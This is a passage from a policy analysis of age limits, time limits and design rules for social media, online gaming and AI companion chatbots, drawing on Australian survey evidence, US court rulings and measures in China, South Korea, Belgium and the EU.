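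About 37% of all the children had an account both before and after, 13% lost all their accounts, and 5% had an account only at the second survey. So roughly seven in ten of the original account holders kept at least one. Researchers asked why, and the children could give several reasons. Half said a platform hadn't yet asked them to verify their age, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% said a check had got their age wrong. Only 10.9% had help from a parent, and 7.4% used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

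The evaluation had no comparison group of children outside the law. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, when more of them would probably have had accounts without the law, so its effect may have been slightly larger than the 10-point fall suggests. The fall could also overstate the effect, because Australian children may have hidden accounts they knew they shouldn't have, just as young American smokers became less willing to admit that they smoked when states raised the tobacco age.

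#### Two smaller studies

Barnes and her colleagues at Newcastle recruited 436 people aged 12 to 16 and followed up 408. Their main test compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over, who should be similar except that the law covers only the younger ones. A sudden difference in social media use at the sixteenth birthday would be evidence that the law was working.

They found no clear difference, but the test was too weak to show much. Only 87 participants were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to be included in the estimate for daily use. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. Newspapers reported that the law had made little difference, but this result was also compatible with a large effect in either direction.

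The same study's simpler figures are more informative. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. If daily use would otherwise have risen as much in the younger group as in the older one, the law reduced it by about 18 points. That is a big assumption, because older teenagers' habits may change for other reasons. This comparison was also not the study's main test. Among 12- and 13-year-olds, daily use barely changed (51% to 49%). More than 85% of the under-16s had used a restricted platform in the previous week.

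Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes the latest results, published in the medical journal *JAMA Pediatrics*. They come from a survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, seven months after the law began. Of these, 57 had lost an account and 60 had been asked by at least one platform to verify their age. But 105 had kept or created an account, so at least 26 of those who lost one had another. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and the comparison is between different teenagers more than two years apart, so it would miss a modest effect if social media use had been rising in the meantime.

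### Weak enforcement or an early stage?

The studies all found that the law has removed some accounts but that most teenagers who want social media still have it. Supporters explain this in two ways, which lead to different predictions.

One explanation is that companies have barely applied the law. AVPA, the trade body for age-checking companies, argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that the Newcastle study therefore did not properly test the law. AVPA's members would profit from stricter checks, but the official evaluation supports the point, since "nobody asked me" was the most common explanation for keeping an account. An editorial by Amrit Kaur Purba, as summarised by BMJ Group, also distinguishes whether a policy works from how well it is implemented.

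If this explanation is right, pressure on the companies should produce results fairly soon. In March 2026 eSafety raised concerns about five platforms and moved towards enforcement. FBC News reports that in June the government promised to double the maximum penalty and let the regulator compel companies to show what they had done. The JAMA Pediatrics survey took place the following month, which was too early to measure the effect of either change.

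Evidence from tobacco regulation gives reason to doubt that partly enforced age limits work. Regular test purchases in Massachusetts made most shops refuse underage customers, yet teenagers smoked no less. Partial enforcement may be even less effective for social media. A teenager who obeys while friends stay online suffers the exclusion that creates the product market trap, so a law that removes a few accounts at random could make those children worse off without making it easier for anyone else to leave.

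In Weekly SA Mirror's *Lessons from Australia’s social media ban for kids*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes research in which teenagers who ignored the ban appeared socially connected and those who complied seemed like outsiders. In *The Problem With Banning Social Media Is That It's Social*, Hendrick thinks this is the opposite of what happened with smoking, which declined as advertising limits and public campaigns changed what a cigarette meant to teenagers.

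The other explanation is that age limits need time to work. Barnes and colleagues write that the full effects may not be evident for a decade, and Michael West Media quotes an expert who recalls that smoking bans took 10 to 20 years to change attitudes. Children who are now 8 don't have the friends, photographs and habits on Instagram that teenagers stood to lose, and they may reach 13 without classmates who use it. Parents of children under 12 made the same point in The Star's *Australia’s social media ban is floundering. Can it still help younger kids?* (2026).

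Some early changes in attitude fit this account. In the official evaluation, the share of children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who agreed that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%, and there was some evidence of a larger drop among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

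But supporters can explain away any failure by asking for more time, unless they say what results they expect and when. The evaluation will survey the children again 12 and 24 months after the law began. If the younger ones are opening accounts as often as earlier children did at their age, the argument about the next generation will look much weaker. Raising the tobacco age in England and Needham produced measurable differences within a few years, though most of the decline in youth smoking had other causes.

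Improve the News quotes the eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, as saying that nobody considers speed limits a failure because some drivers speed. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects perfect compliance, but seven in ten account holders kept an account, which is a much higher rate of failure. A limit that most people break may also teach children to take the next limit less seriously.

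#### What children may lose

Australia's Human Rights Commission warns in AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use* that excluding young people from social media may isolate them and cut them off from information and support. The same article describes a study of more than 100,000 Australian schoolchildren in which heavy users and non-users had lower well-being than moderate users. Non-users may have had lower well-being because children with few friends have less reason to use social media, so the study does not show that an age limit would harm children.

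ThePrint reports that in a February 2026 survey of 1,027 Australians aged 10 to 17, about half of teenagers said they were getting less news since the law began. However, 65.4% of the children in the official evaluation said the law had not affected them at all. Some costs and benefits will become visible only if enforcement improves.

More surprisingly, among parents whose children used social media, the share who did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Children may be hiding their use, or parents may assume that the law has stopped it. Either way, fewer parents can help if something goes wrong.

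Teenagers did not seem to replace social media with chatbots. Holt (2026), in *Australia's Social Media Ban For Under-16s Has Had Limited Impact So Far*, notes that the evaluation found no significant change in chatbot use, although children used messaging services and online games more often. In the Newcastle study, more teenagers said they had cut their time with AI companions since the law began than said they had increased it.

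Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's highest court. The case concerns the implied freedom of political communication, which gave little protection to cigarette branding but plainly covers some Reddit posts. In November 2026 the government's lawyer called the law a modest and justified limit on political expression.

### Other countries

Other governments have moved towards minimum ages without waiting for results from Australia. France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a minimum age of 15, and Britain announced in June that it would follow Australia's approach for under-16s, with some additional restrictions. The Wire reports that the British ban is due in 2027 and that Malaysia, Indonesia and Greece are pursuing their own. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds Spain, Norway and Türkiye. Many of these were still proposals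 in mid-2026, and the minimum ages are 15 or 16.

A national ban does little to stop children from using a VPN to join a service as if they were in another country, but few Australian children have needed to do this. As more countries adopt limits, companies will have more reason to build good age checks, because they can spread the cost over more users.

### Age checks in American courts

Age limits set by American states must comply with the First Amendment, which protects children's speech as well as adults'. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the US Supreme Court let states ban the sale to minors of sexual material that adults may buy. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to recognise a general power to decide which ideas children may see. A state can ban tobacco sales to 15-year-olds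 without the First Amendment justification it would need to restrict their access to speech.

#### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

A 2023 Texas law requires websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Pornography companies argued that this burdened adults, who have a right to see the material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three.

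Justice Thomas reasoned that a state may keep this material from minors under *Ginsberg*, and that this power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age, as with alcohol. In his view, adults have no right to avoid the check, so the burden on them is only incidental to a rule about children. The law was therefore subject to intermediate rather than strict scrutiny, and it passed.

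Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the law singled out speech by its content and burdened adults' access to it, and that the Court should therefore have applied strict scrutiny. She thought Texas might have passed even that test. She also rejected the comparison with showing ID at the door, because a website visitor hands over personal information linked to their viewing and cannot be sure who will see it.

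*Paxton* made online age checks themselves much easier to defend. It did not settle whether states may set a minimum age for social media, because its reasoning depends on minors having no right to see the material being restricted, and most of what a 15-year-old finds on Instagram is legal for them to see.

#### From the trial courts to the Eleventh Circuit

Trial judges blocked several early laws. In April 2025 one permanently stopped Ohio from requiring parental consent for users under 16. The law exempted product-review sites and established news outlets, which made it look like a rule about content. In December 2025 another judge suspended a Texas law that required app stores to verify every customer's age and obtain a parent's consent for each download by a minor. He compared it to requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door. Both states appealed, Ohio to the Sixth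 Circuit and Texas to the Fifth.

Florida's law, passed in 2024, bars children under 14 from having social media accounts and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. A judge suspended it with a preliminary injunction in 2025, finding it too blunt. On 14 October 2026, three judges of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, unanimously overturned the injunction. The court said the law restricts speech but "likely does so in a content-neutral manner" (White, 2026, *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law*).

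The reason is how Florida defined the platforms its law covers. The law applies to a platform only if at least a tenth of its daily users under 16 average two hours or more on it on the days they use it. The platform must also select content with algorithms that analyse data about users, and have at least one listed feature, such as endless scrolling, autoplay or push notifications. None of these conditions depends on what anyone says, so the law treats a platform about football the same as one about politics, and either could avoid the law by removing the listed features.

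The judges therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. They accepted that protecting minors from social media addiction is an important interest, and found that the law probably did not burden much more speech than necessary. The ruling concerns the injunction, so the case now returns to the trial court.

NetChoice, an internet trade group that brought the case with another industry body, said it would continue to fight for free expression and for parents' right to decide. The argument about parents has some force, because Florida bans accounts for under-14s even when their parents approve. Critics can also cite *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law barring convicted sex offenders from social media. North Carolina also had a serious interest, but the justices thought its law blocked too much lawful speech.

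Critics can also argue from the law's own definition that if endless scrolling and autoplay cause the problem, Florida could ban those features for children and let them keep their accounts. A similar argument about a narrower alternative helped defeat Massachusetts's outdoor tobacco advertising rule. Florida can answer that its rule doesn't apply to platforms without those features. That answer would be stronger if the evidence of harm to teenagers were as settled as the evidence on tobacco.

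The next day, the Eleventh Circuit also rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law that requires platforms to verify all users' ages and obtain parental consent for those under 16. According to extracts of the opinion published in Reason, the judges did not decide whether the law was constitutional. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law as a whole, so it had to show that a substantial share of the law's applications were invalid. It had not even supplied a full list of which of its members the law covered. A single company could still challenge how Georgia applies the law to it.

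In August 2025 the Supreme Court declined to block a similar Mississippi law while a lawsuit continued. Justice Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, agreed with that outcome because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured stopping the law immediately, but he wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. His view is a reason for states not to read too much into orders that let a law take effect for the time being.

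### Age limits for AI companions

Australia's minimum age for social media does not cover a typical AI companion, because the law applies to services that let people interact with one another. A parent who refuses a child a companion also does little to isolate them, because a companion's appeal, unlike social media's, depends little on whether friends use it. But companion chats are private and harder for parents to supervise, which strengthens the case for requiring companies to check users' ages.

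The most far-reaching American proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18. It would also require them to verify the age of every chatbot user, including existing ones, by a method more reliable than asking for a date of birth. Chatbots would have to state regularly that they are not human, and companies could be fined up to $100,000 for offering minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide.

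The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that adults would have to identify themselves to use ordinary chatbots, and that the definition of a companion is broad enough to include general assistants. Identification is a more serious problem for chatbots than it was for social media because people tell chatbots about illnesses and debts that they would never post publicly, so linking an identity document to the account creates a much more sensitive record. A company could reduce the risk by having a separate firm check the document and report only whether the user is old enough.

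In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that companies could not meet this standard and that the bill would amount to a complete ban. He signed a milder law that lets minors use companion chatbots but requires extra protection for users the company knows are minors.

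If a company has a duty only when it knows a user's age, it has a reason not to find out. A separate Californian law will partly remove this problem from January 2027. Whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the user's age, and the device will tell apps which age group the user belongs to. An app that receives this signal can no longer claim not to know. The method still relies on an honest answer, but a parent setting up a child's first phone is more likely to give one than a child opening an account alone.

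#### Character.AI's own limit

Character.AI, the company in the Florida lawsuit over a boy's suicide, set an age limit without waiting for a law. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited these conversations to two hours a day and reduced the limit over time. Teenagers kept access to other features, such as making videos and stories. The company said it would check ages using both its own age-estimation software and an outside company.

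The company said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so the change probably cost it much less than a similar limit would cost Instagram. It also faced several lawsuits and the prospect of legislation. Tobacco companies also accepted voluntary limits when they feared something worse. A voluntary limit can protect children quickly, but it does not bind competitors, and teenagers who lose a companion on one app can look for one on another app with weaker safeguards. Some had formed strong attachments to their companions, so a ban could distress the users it aimed to protect.

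#### Liability for failing to check

Some American legal scholars propose relying on the courts instead of a fixed age limit. A company would be liable if it failed to take reasonable steps to keep minors out or to apply suitable protections, and a child was harmed as a result. The law already treats some dangers this way. For example, a homeowner may have to fence a swimming pool because children foreseeably wander in.

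The proposal avoids some of the obstacles that other lawsuits face. Section 230 is less of a barrier, because failing to check age is the company's own conduct rather than something a user posted. A duty to check age is also content-neutral if it applies whatever users discuss. Many companies already ban young children in their terms of service, so they can hardly argue that enforcing their own rule would violate their freedom of expression. Courts could adjust what counts as a reasonable check as the technology improves, whereas a statute might name a method that soon becomes obsolete.

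Judges disagree about whether an app is a "product" under product liability law. A federal court in California has allowed product liability claims over weak age checks to proceed, while a state court there held that social media is not a product because it is not tangible. Lawyers can argue ordinary negligence instead, as they did in Kaley's case, but they still have to link a missing age check to a particular child's injury.

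Liability also gives companies less guidance than a statute. One jury might find software that wrongly passes 5% of 15-year-olds reasonable while another finds it careless, especially after hearing about a child who was among the 5%. Cautious companies would demand documents from more adults, who would have had no vote on that burden. A legislature could avoid some of this by setting an acceptable error rate, provided that someone tested the companies' systems as regularly as inspectors test tobacco shops.

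## Limits on time, feeds and design: the digital counterparts of the portion cap

A milder rule than a minimum age lets children keep their accounts but limits how long they can use them or changes how the software behaves. Virginia's law sets a time limit, and California's mainly changes the feed. In 2026, one federal judge blocked Virginia's law and another refused to block California's.

### Virginia's one-hour default

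Virginia's Senate Bill 854 requires each social media platform to use "commercially reasonable methods" to find out whether a user is under 16, and to limit under-16s to one hour a day on that service. A parent can raise or lower the limit. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and gave companies 30 days to correct a violation before the state could seek penalties of up to $7,500 per violation.

A one-hour daily limit, like New York's 16-ounce limit on cups, sets a standard size that people can exceed with some effort. Virginia's version is stricter in that a parent has to approve any extra time. But it applies to each app separately, so a teenager who used to spend three hours a day on TikTok can spend one hour there, one on Instagram and one on Snapchat, much like buying a second cup. Preventing this would require a shared record of users' time across competing companies, like Norway's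 record of gambling losses.

#### Why a judge blocked it

NetChoice, the trade group that also challenged Florida's and Georgia's laws, sued before the limit took effect. Judge Patricia Giles of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia suspended it on 27 February 2026 in her *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). Much of her reasoning concerns the law's definition of social media, which excludes interactive gaming and services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment, online shopping or material chosen by the provider. A 15-year-old could therefore read a sports site all day but would need a parent's permission to spend more than an hour on YouTube.

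Giles concluded that the law was content-based, because officials would have to examine a site's subject matter to decide whether the limit applied. She relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling against a town that had different rules for political signs and other signs. Those rules were content-based because they distinguished between subjects, even though they did not favour any party. She also objected that Virginia favoured material chosen by companies over material posted by users. Virginia's lawyers had defended this by arguing that binge-watching the cartoon *Bluey* is less worrying than "doomscrolling on Instagram".

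The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. NetChoice accepted that Virginia had an interest in protecting children, and Giles found that interest compelling. But she thought the state had less restrictive ways to pursue it, since parents can already restrict their children's phones or use the platforms' own controls. Virginia replied that parents were not using those controls. Giles answered that the state could run advertising campaigns to teach them how.

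Virginia also compared its limit to a law that the Supreme Court had suggested might be acceptable, which would require concert promoters to turn away children whose parents had forbidden them to attend. Giles saw an important difference, because in the concert example parents make the rule and the state enforces it, whereas Virginia had made the rule itself and left parents to lift it. This objection is a problem for any state that wants to use defaults, since they mainly affect families who would never have set a limit themselves.

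Giles found that the law burdened too much speech, including that of adults, because everyone would have to show their age before using a platform freely. Her ruling cites NetChoice's example of a child who could not watch a church service on YouTube if it lasted more than an hour. The burden on adults seems to be the weakest part of the case against the law. The statute suggests a "neutral age screen", usually a box asking for a date of birth, which takes a few seconds to fill in. But a child can enter a false date just as quickly, so Virginia could make the limit effective only by demanding more from adults.

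Giles thought the law would probably fail even under intermediate scrutiny. Virginia said it was concerned about addiction but had exempted gaming, although the World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder and has no equivalent diagnosis for social media.

#### The appeal

Virginia argues that its one-hour limit covers social platforms "no matter the subject matter, messages, or viewpoints on their pages" (quoted in MediaPost's *Virginia AG Fights To Restore Mandatory Social Media Time Limits*). In its opening brief, Virginia (2026) presents the limit as a starting point for parents and complains that NetChoice challenged the whole law without building a factual record of how it would apply.

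NetChoice's lawyers reply in *Appellee's Brief* (Murphy, Xi and Anderson, 2026) that the same reasoning would let a state ration page-turning novels on an e-reader. They also point out that the law covers sites nobody accuses of being addictive, such as College Confidential, a forum about university applications. The comparison with novels is a good answer to anyone who treats popularity as proof of addiction. It is weaker against evidence that people use a product more than they want to, such as Allcott and colleagues', though Virginia would need evidence of this kind about children.

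The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states, refused in spring 2026 to let Virginia enforce the law during the appeal. It refused again on 24 August, voting 2–1, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). At the hearing in late October, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested he would support the injunction, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*. The court has not yet decided the appeal.

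Other appeals courts have allowed stricter laws. Florida may enforce its ban on accounts for under-14s, and in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit revived Ohio's requirement of parental consent for under-16s (Law360, *Split 6th Circ. Revives Ohio's Social Media Age Limit Law*). Children in Virginia keep unlimited access because a judge blocked a one-hour default, even though children in Florida can lose their accounts altogether. Drafting explains part of the difference, because Florida's definition of a platform does not mention subject matter. Virginia could delete its exemptions for news and sports, but its limit would then restrict more speech and look less narrow.

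New York's drink rule failed because an appointed board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. Virginia's legislature passed its limit unanimously, so nobody could make that objection, but the vote did not protect the limit from a First Amendment challenge. If New York's City Council had passed the drink rule, the companies would have had no comparable First Amendment argument, because limiting the size of a drink does not restrict speech.

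### California's addictive feeds

California's Senate Bill 976, passed in 2024, restricts addictive feeds, which it defines as feeds that recommend or rank users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Companies may not give such a feed to anyone they know is under 18 unless a parent consents. With consent, the child's time on the feed is limited to one hour a day by default, but the parent can change the limit. From January 2027, companies will have to assess users' ages rather than apply the rules only to users they know are minors.

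Under California's law, a teenager can still search for a subject, follow particular people and see their posts, or exchange private messages. A platform can also offer the next video in a series by the same person, as long as the user has to start it. California's one-hour limit therefore applies to one part of a service, whereas Virginia's covers all of it, including writing posts.

#### Moody v. NetChoice

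The companies' main argument comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views they expressed. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that when Facebook or YouTube removes hate speech from its main feed, it makes an expressive choice, as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override that choice to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

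Kagan did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a concurring opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether an algorithm that just shows each user what they will probably like expresses anything. The two opinions left room for California's law.

NetChoice first challenged the California law on behalf of the whole industry and mostly lost. Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit that whether a feed is the platform's own expression depends on the details of that feed. At one extreme a feed expresses a platform's own message, and at the other it reflects "users' revealed preferences to them", so the companies would have to bring their own cases. The court blocked a rule that let parents hide the number of likes on posts. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law, explains in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed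 Regulation* that the judges found this rule content-based and thought California could have encouraged voluntary filters.

#### A mirror or a message

Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to suspend the feed rules or the one-hour default. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026).

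Davila separated two stages in building a feed. First, a company removes posts that break its written rules, such as hate speech. Davila accepted that this is expression, and California's law does not interfere with it. Next, software predicts how likely a particular user is to like, comment on or finish each remaining post, and combines the predictions into a score. Davila saw no message in the scores, since a company can show someone cat videos without having decided that cats are good.

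The companies replied that their employees design this software and choose its goals. This argument has some force, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a company gives a weight of 1 to the chance of a like, 5 to the chance of a comment and 2 to the chance that the user finishes the video.

| Video | Like | Comment | Finish | Score if comments count 5 | Score if comments count 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
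| Cat | 30% | 2% | 80% | 2.0 | 1.94 |
| Political argument | 10% | 30% | 40% | 2.4 | 1.5 |

With a weight of 5 on comments, the user sees the political argument first. If an engineer cuts that weight to 2, the user sees the cat first, although nothing about the user has changed. The company has influenced what millions of people see, which an ordinary mirror doesn't do. Davila answered that choosing a goal such as engagement is not itself a message. The company decides to show whatever is interesting, and the software works out what that is. That seems right when the only aim is to keep people watching. It is less clearly right when a company lowers the weight on comments because it thinks angry arguments are bad for its users.

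Davila also adopted a description of feeds as "dumb pipes" that emit whatever they are fed, a phrase from Justice Alito's separate opinion in *Moody*, which only two other justices joined. The description doesn't fit California's case well, because a passive pipe would hardly need regulating. Elsewhere Davila noted that a recommendation system may promote self-harm material that the company condemns in its own rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, reports that at a hearing in June the state described a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video appeared in her feed. California's better argument is that feeds can have such powerful effects without expressing an opinion.

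The companies also cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on using data about doctors' prescriptions to market drugs to them. Davila replied that the drug companies in that case already had a message and used the data to deliver it better. The companies also claimed that the law violates teenagers' right to receive information. Davila answered that teenagers can still search for anything on the platform.

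Critics find the answer about searching inadequate. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, argues that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful material efficiently. YouTube holds about 20 billion videos, and people can't search for something they don't know exists. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation's case to the appeals court focuses on teenagers' right to receive recommended posts from other users. This argument, probably the most serious threat to the law, does not depend on whether the feed is the company's speech, because the posts in it are plainly other users' speech.

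Meta says the rule would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Later in August, Davila also refused to suspend the law during the appeal, finding that the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene. Davila wrote that further evidence could show that the rules are unconstitutional.

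#### Would a different feed reduce use?

The best evidence comes from a large experiment during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, gave a random group of consenting adults on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months. This group spent substantially less time on the platforms than people who kept the usual feed. But its Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, and its members on both platforms saw more material from untrustworthy sources.

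California's rule covers every large platform, so teenagers would have fewer personalised feeds to move to. The experiment also suggests that removing ranking has a drawback, because ranking software pushes down some bad material as well as promoting absorbing posts. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on teenagers with short videos, where following accounts matters less and a chronological feed might be much duller.

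### What happened when governments limited gaming

China has gone furthest in limiting children's time. In November 2019 it restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10pm and 8am. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8pm to 9pm, on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players have to register with their real names, and Tencent, the largest gaming company, uses facial recognition to catch children on adults' accounts.

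In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, David Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested China's 2019 limits using records of about 7 billion hours of play. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week, and found no credible fall in it after the limits began. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before.

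The records did not include players' ages, so adults' playing may have hidden a change among children. If children made up a fifth of heavy players and half of them stopped, the total would fall by 10%. Such a fall would be easy to detect in a sample this large, unless adults started playing more at the same time. The study is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect but can't exclude a moderate one. It also doesn't cover the much stricter 2021 limits.

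Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of time spent on its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. The true fall may be smaller, because the company can count only the minors it recognises. A 14-year-old playing on a grandmother's account is counted as an adult. Companies also have an interest in telling the Chinese government that its policy has worked.

In November 2011, South Korea introduced a curfew that barred under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6am. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2014. Studies found little lasting change in how much teenagers slept or used the internet. The law exempted mobile games, which grew more popular while it was in force, and teenagers could log in with a parent's identity number. In 2021, Minecraft's owner required Korean players to be at least 19, because it had moved the game to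 an account system that did not support the curfew. South Korea abolished the curfew from January 2022 and left families to choose their own hours.

Limits that teenagers can dismiss themselves seem to achieve even less. TikTok gives under-18s a default limit of 60 minutes, after which they can enter a passcode and continue within seconds. In an internal test, made public through a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024, the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Allcott and colleagues' tool reduced use by 16% among adults, who could not lift their limits until the next day. Virginia's parental lock is harder to dismiss than TikTok's limit but easier to get around than Allcott and colleagues', since a teenager might persuade a parent or give a false age.

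### Rules on design

Time limits interrupt the person using a product but leave the product unchanged. Design rules are meant to make stopping easier, or they ban a feature that lawmakers consider harmful no matter how long people use it.

#### Loot boxes in Belgium

A loot box is a package in a video game that may contain a rare item or something worthless, depending on chance. In April 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes in several popular games met the country's legal definition of gambling, because players staked money on chance and could win or lose. Companies without a gambling licence had to remove the boxes or risk prosecution.

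Some large companies complied. Electronic Arts stopped selling Belgian players the currency used to buy random packs in its football games, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games from the country. But Leon Xiao's *Breaking Ban* (2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium still made money from random rewards in 2022, and concluded that Belgium was barely enforcing the rule.

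A ban that only careful companies obey may leave children with the worse products. It may also mislead parents, who could assume that any game still on sale in Belgium is free of gambling. Australia's age limit had similar early results, but Belgium has to police thousands of games from around the world, while Australia named only ten platforms.

Regulation also depends on how the law defines gambling. In 2022 the highest Dutch administrative court cancelled a €10 million penalty against Electronic Arts because it considered opening packs part of a broader game of skill, not a separate game of chance. The same packs that counted as gambling across the border were therefore legal in the Netherlands.

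#### The European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to mental health and children. It doesn't list banned features, but the European Commission can investigate a design and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

In April 2024 TikTok introduced a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos and inviting friends. Within weeks the Commission opened an investigation and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok withdrew the programme and in August made a binding promise not to bring it back in the EU.

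Action against existing features has taken much longer. The Commission opened a broader investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and announced preliminary findings two years later. It considered that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations probably broke the law, and that TikTok's time limits were too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable endless scrolling over time and introduce effective breaks, including at night. TikTok rejected the findings. Stopping a feature is easier before users and advertisers depend on it, so regulators have a reason to look at AI companions early.

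The Digital Services Act also makes large platforms offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Unlike California, it leaves the personalised feed as the default for adults. In October 2025 a Dutch court ruled that Meta had undermined this choice by making the alternative hard to find and by switching people back to the personalised feed, so that they had to opt out again. The court ordered Meta to respect users' choices.

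The Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to cover addictive design more directly, along with manipulative interfaces and features such as loot boxes. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on the most addictive practices for minors. Supporters say that specific rules would spare regulators a long investigation of each company. Industry groups reply that existing laws already cover these practices and that the EU should enforce those laws before writing new ones. The slow TikTok case supports the complaint about delay, but it also shows that new rules would rely on the same slow enforcement.

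#### Warning labels

In June 2024 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called for warning labels on social media and cited the success of those on tobacco. Minnesota, California and New York passed laws requiring them in 2025. California's applies to minors from January 2027. They will see a warning they can dismiss when they first open a platform each day. After three hours of use, an unskippable warning will fill most of the screen for 30 seconds, and it will reappear every hour after that.

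The later warnings are partly a time limit, because they make users wait thirty seconds. That is a short wait, but free-refill customers drank less when they had to walk a few steps for a refill, and a pause gives people a moment to notice how long they have been scrolling. The pause may therefore reduce use more than the wording does, though no study has yet separated the two effects.

The wording of warning labels causes the legal difficulty. Under *Zauderer*, states have the most freedom to require statements that are factual and uncontroversial, and the effect of social media on mental health is disputed. California's label largely reports what the Surgeon General has said, and that report is accurate even if he was wrong, but a court might still consider the label's overall message. In November 2025 a federal judge suspended a Colorado law requiring notices about social media's effects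 on young people, finding that it probably compelled speech unconstitutionally. A label that stated only how long the user had been online would be much easier to defend in court and might be just as useful.

### Break reminders for AI companions

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to tell users known to be minors, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking, but legislators removed that rule. New York requires a reminder every three hours, for adults as well as children, that the user is not talking to a human.

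In December 2025, China's internet regulator drafted rules on human-like AI that would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The rules would also bar companies from making emotional dependence a design goal and require them to step in when users showed signs of it. Companies would have to let people leave easily and stop the conversation when asked.

California's reminder appears after three hours, which is long enough that someone who talks to a companion for two hours after school and two hours before bed might never see it. Before California passed its law, Character.AI had already introduced a notice that appears after one hour.

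There is little direct evidence on whether these reminders work. The closest comparison comes from online gambling, where Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive plays on an online slot machine. A plain message led 0.67% of players to stop, and a more carefully written one led 1.39% to stop. The better wording doubled the effect, but more than 98% of players continued after either message.

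Reminding people that a companion is not human may help even less, because most users already know. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have warned that these reminders could hurt lonely users by making them notice that nobody is there. A suggestion to take a break does not carry the same risk, so lawmakers could test the two messages separately.

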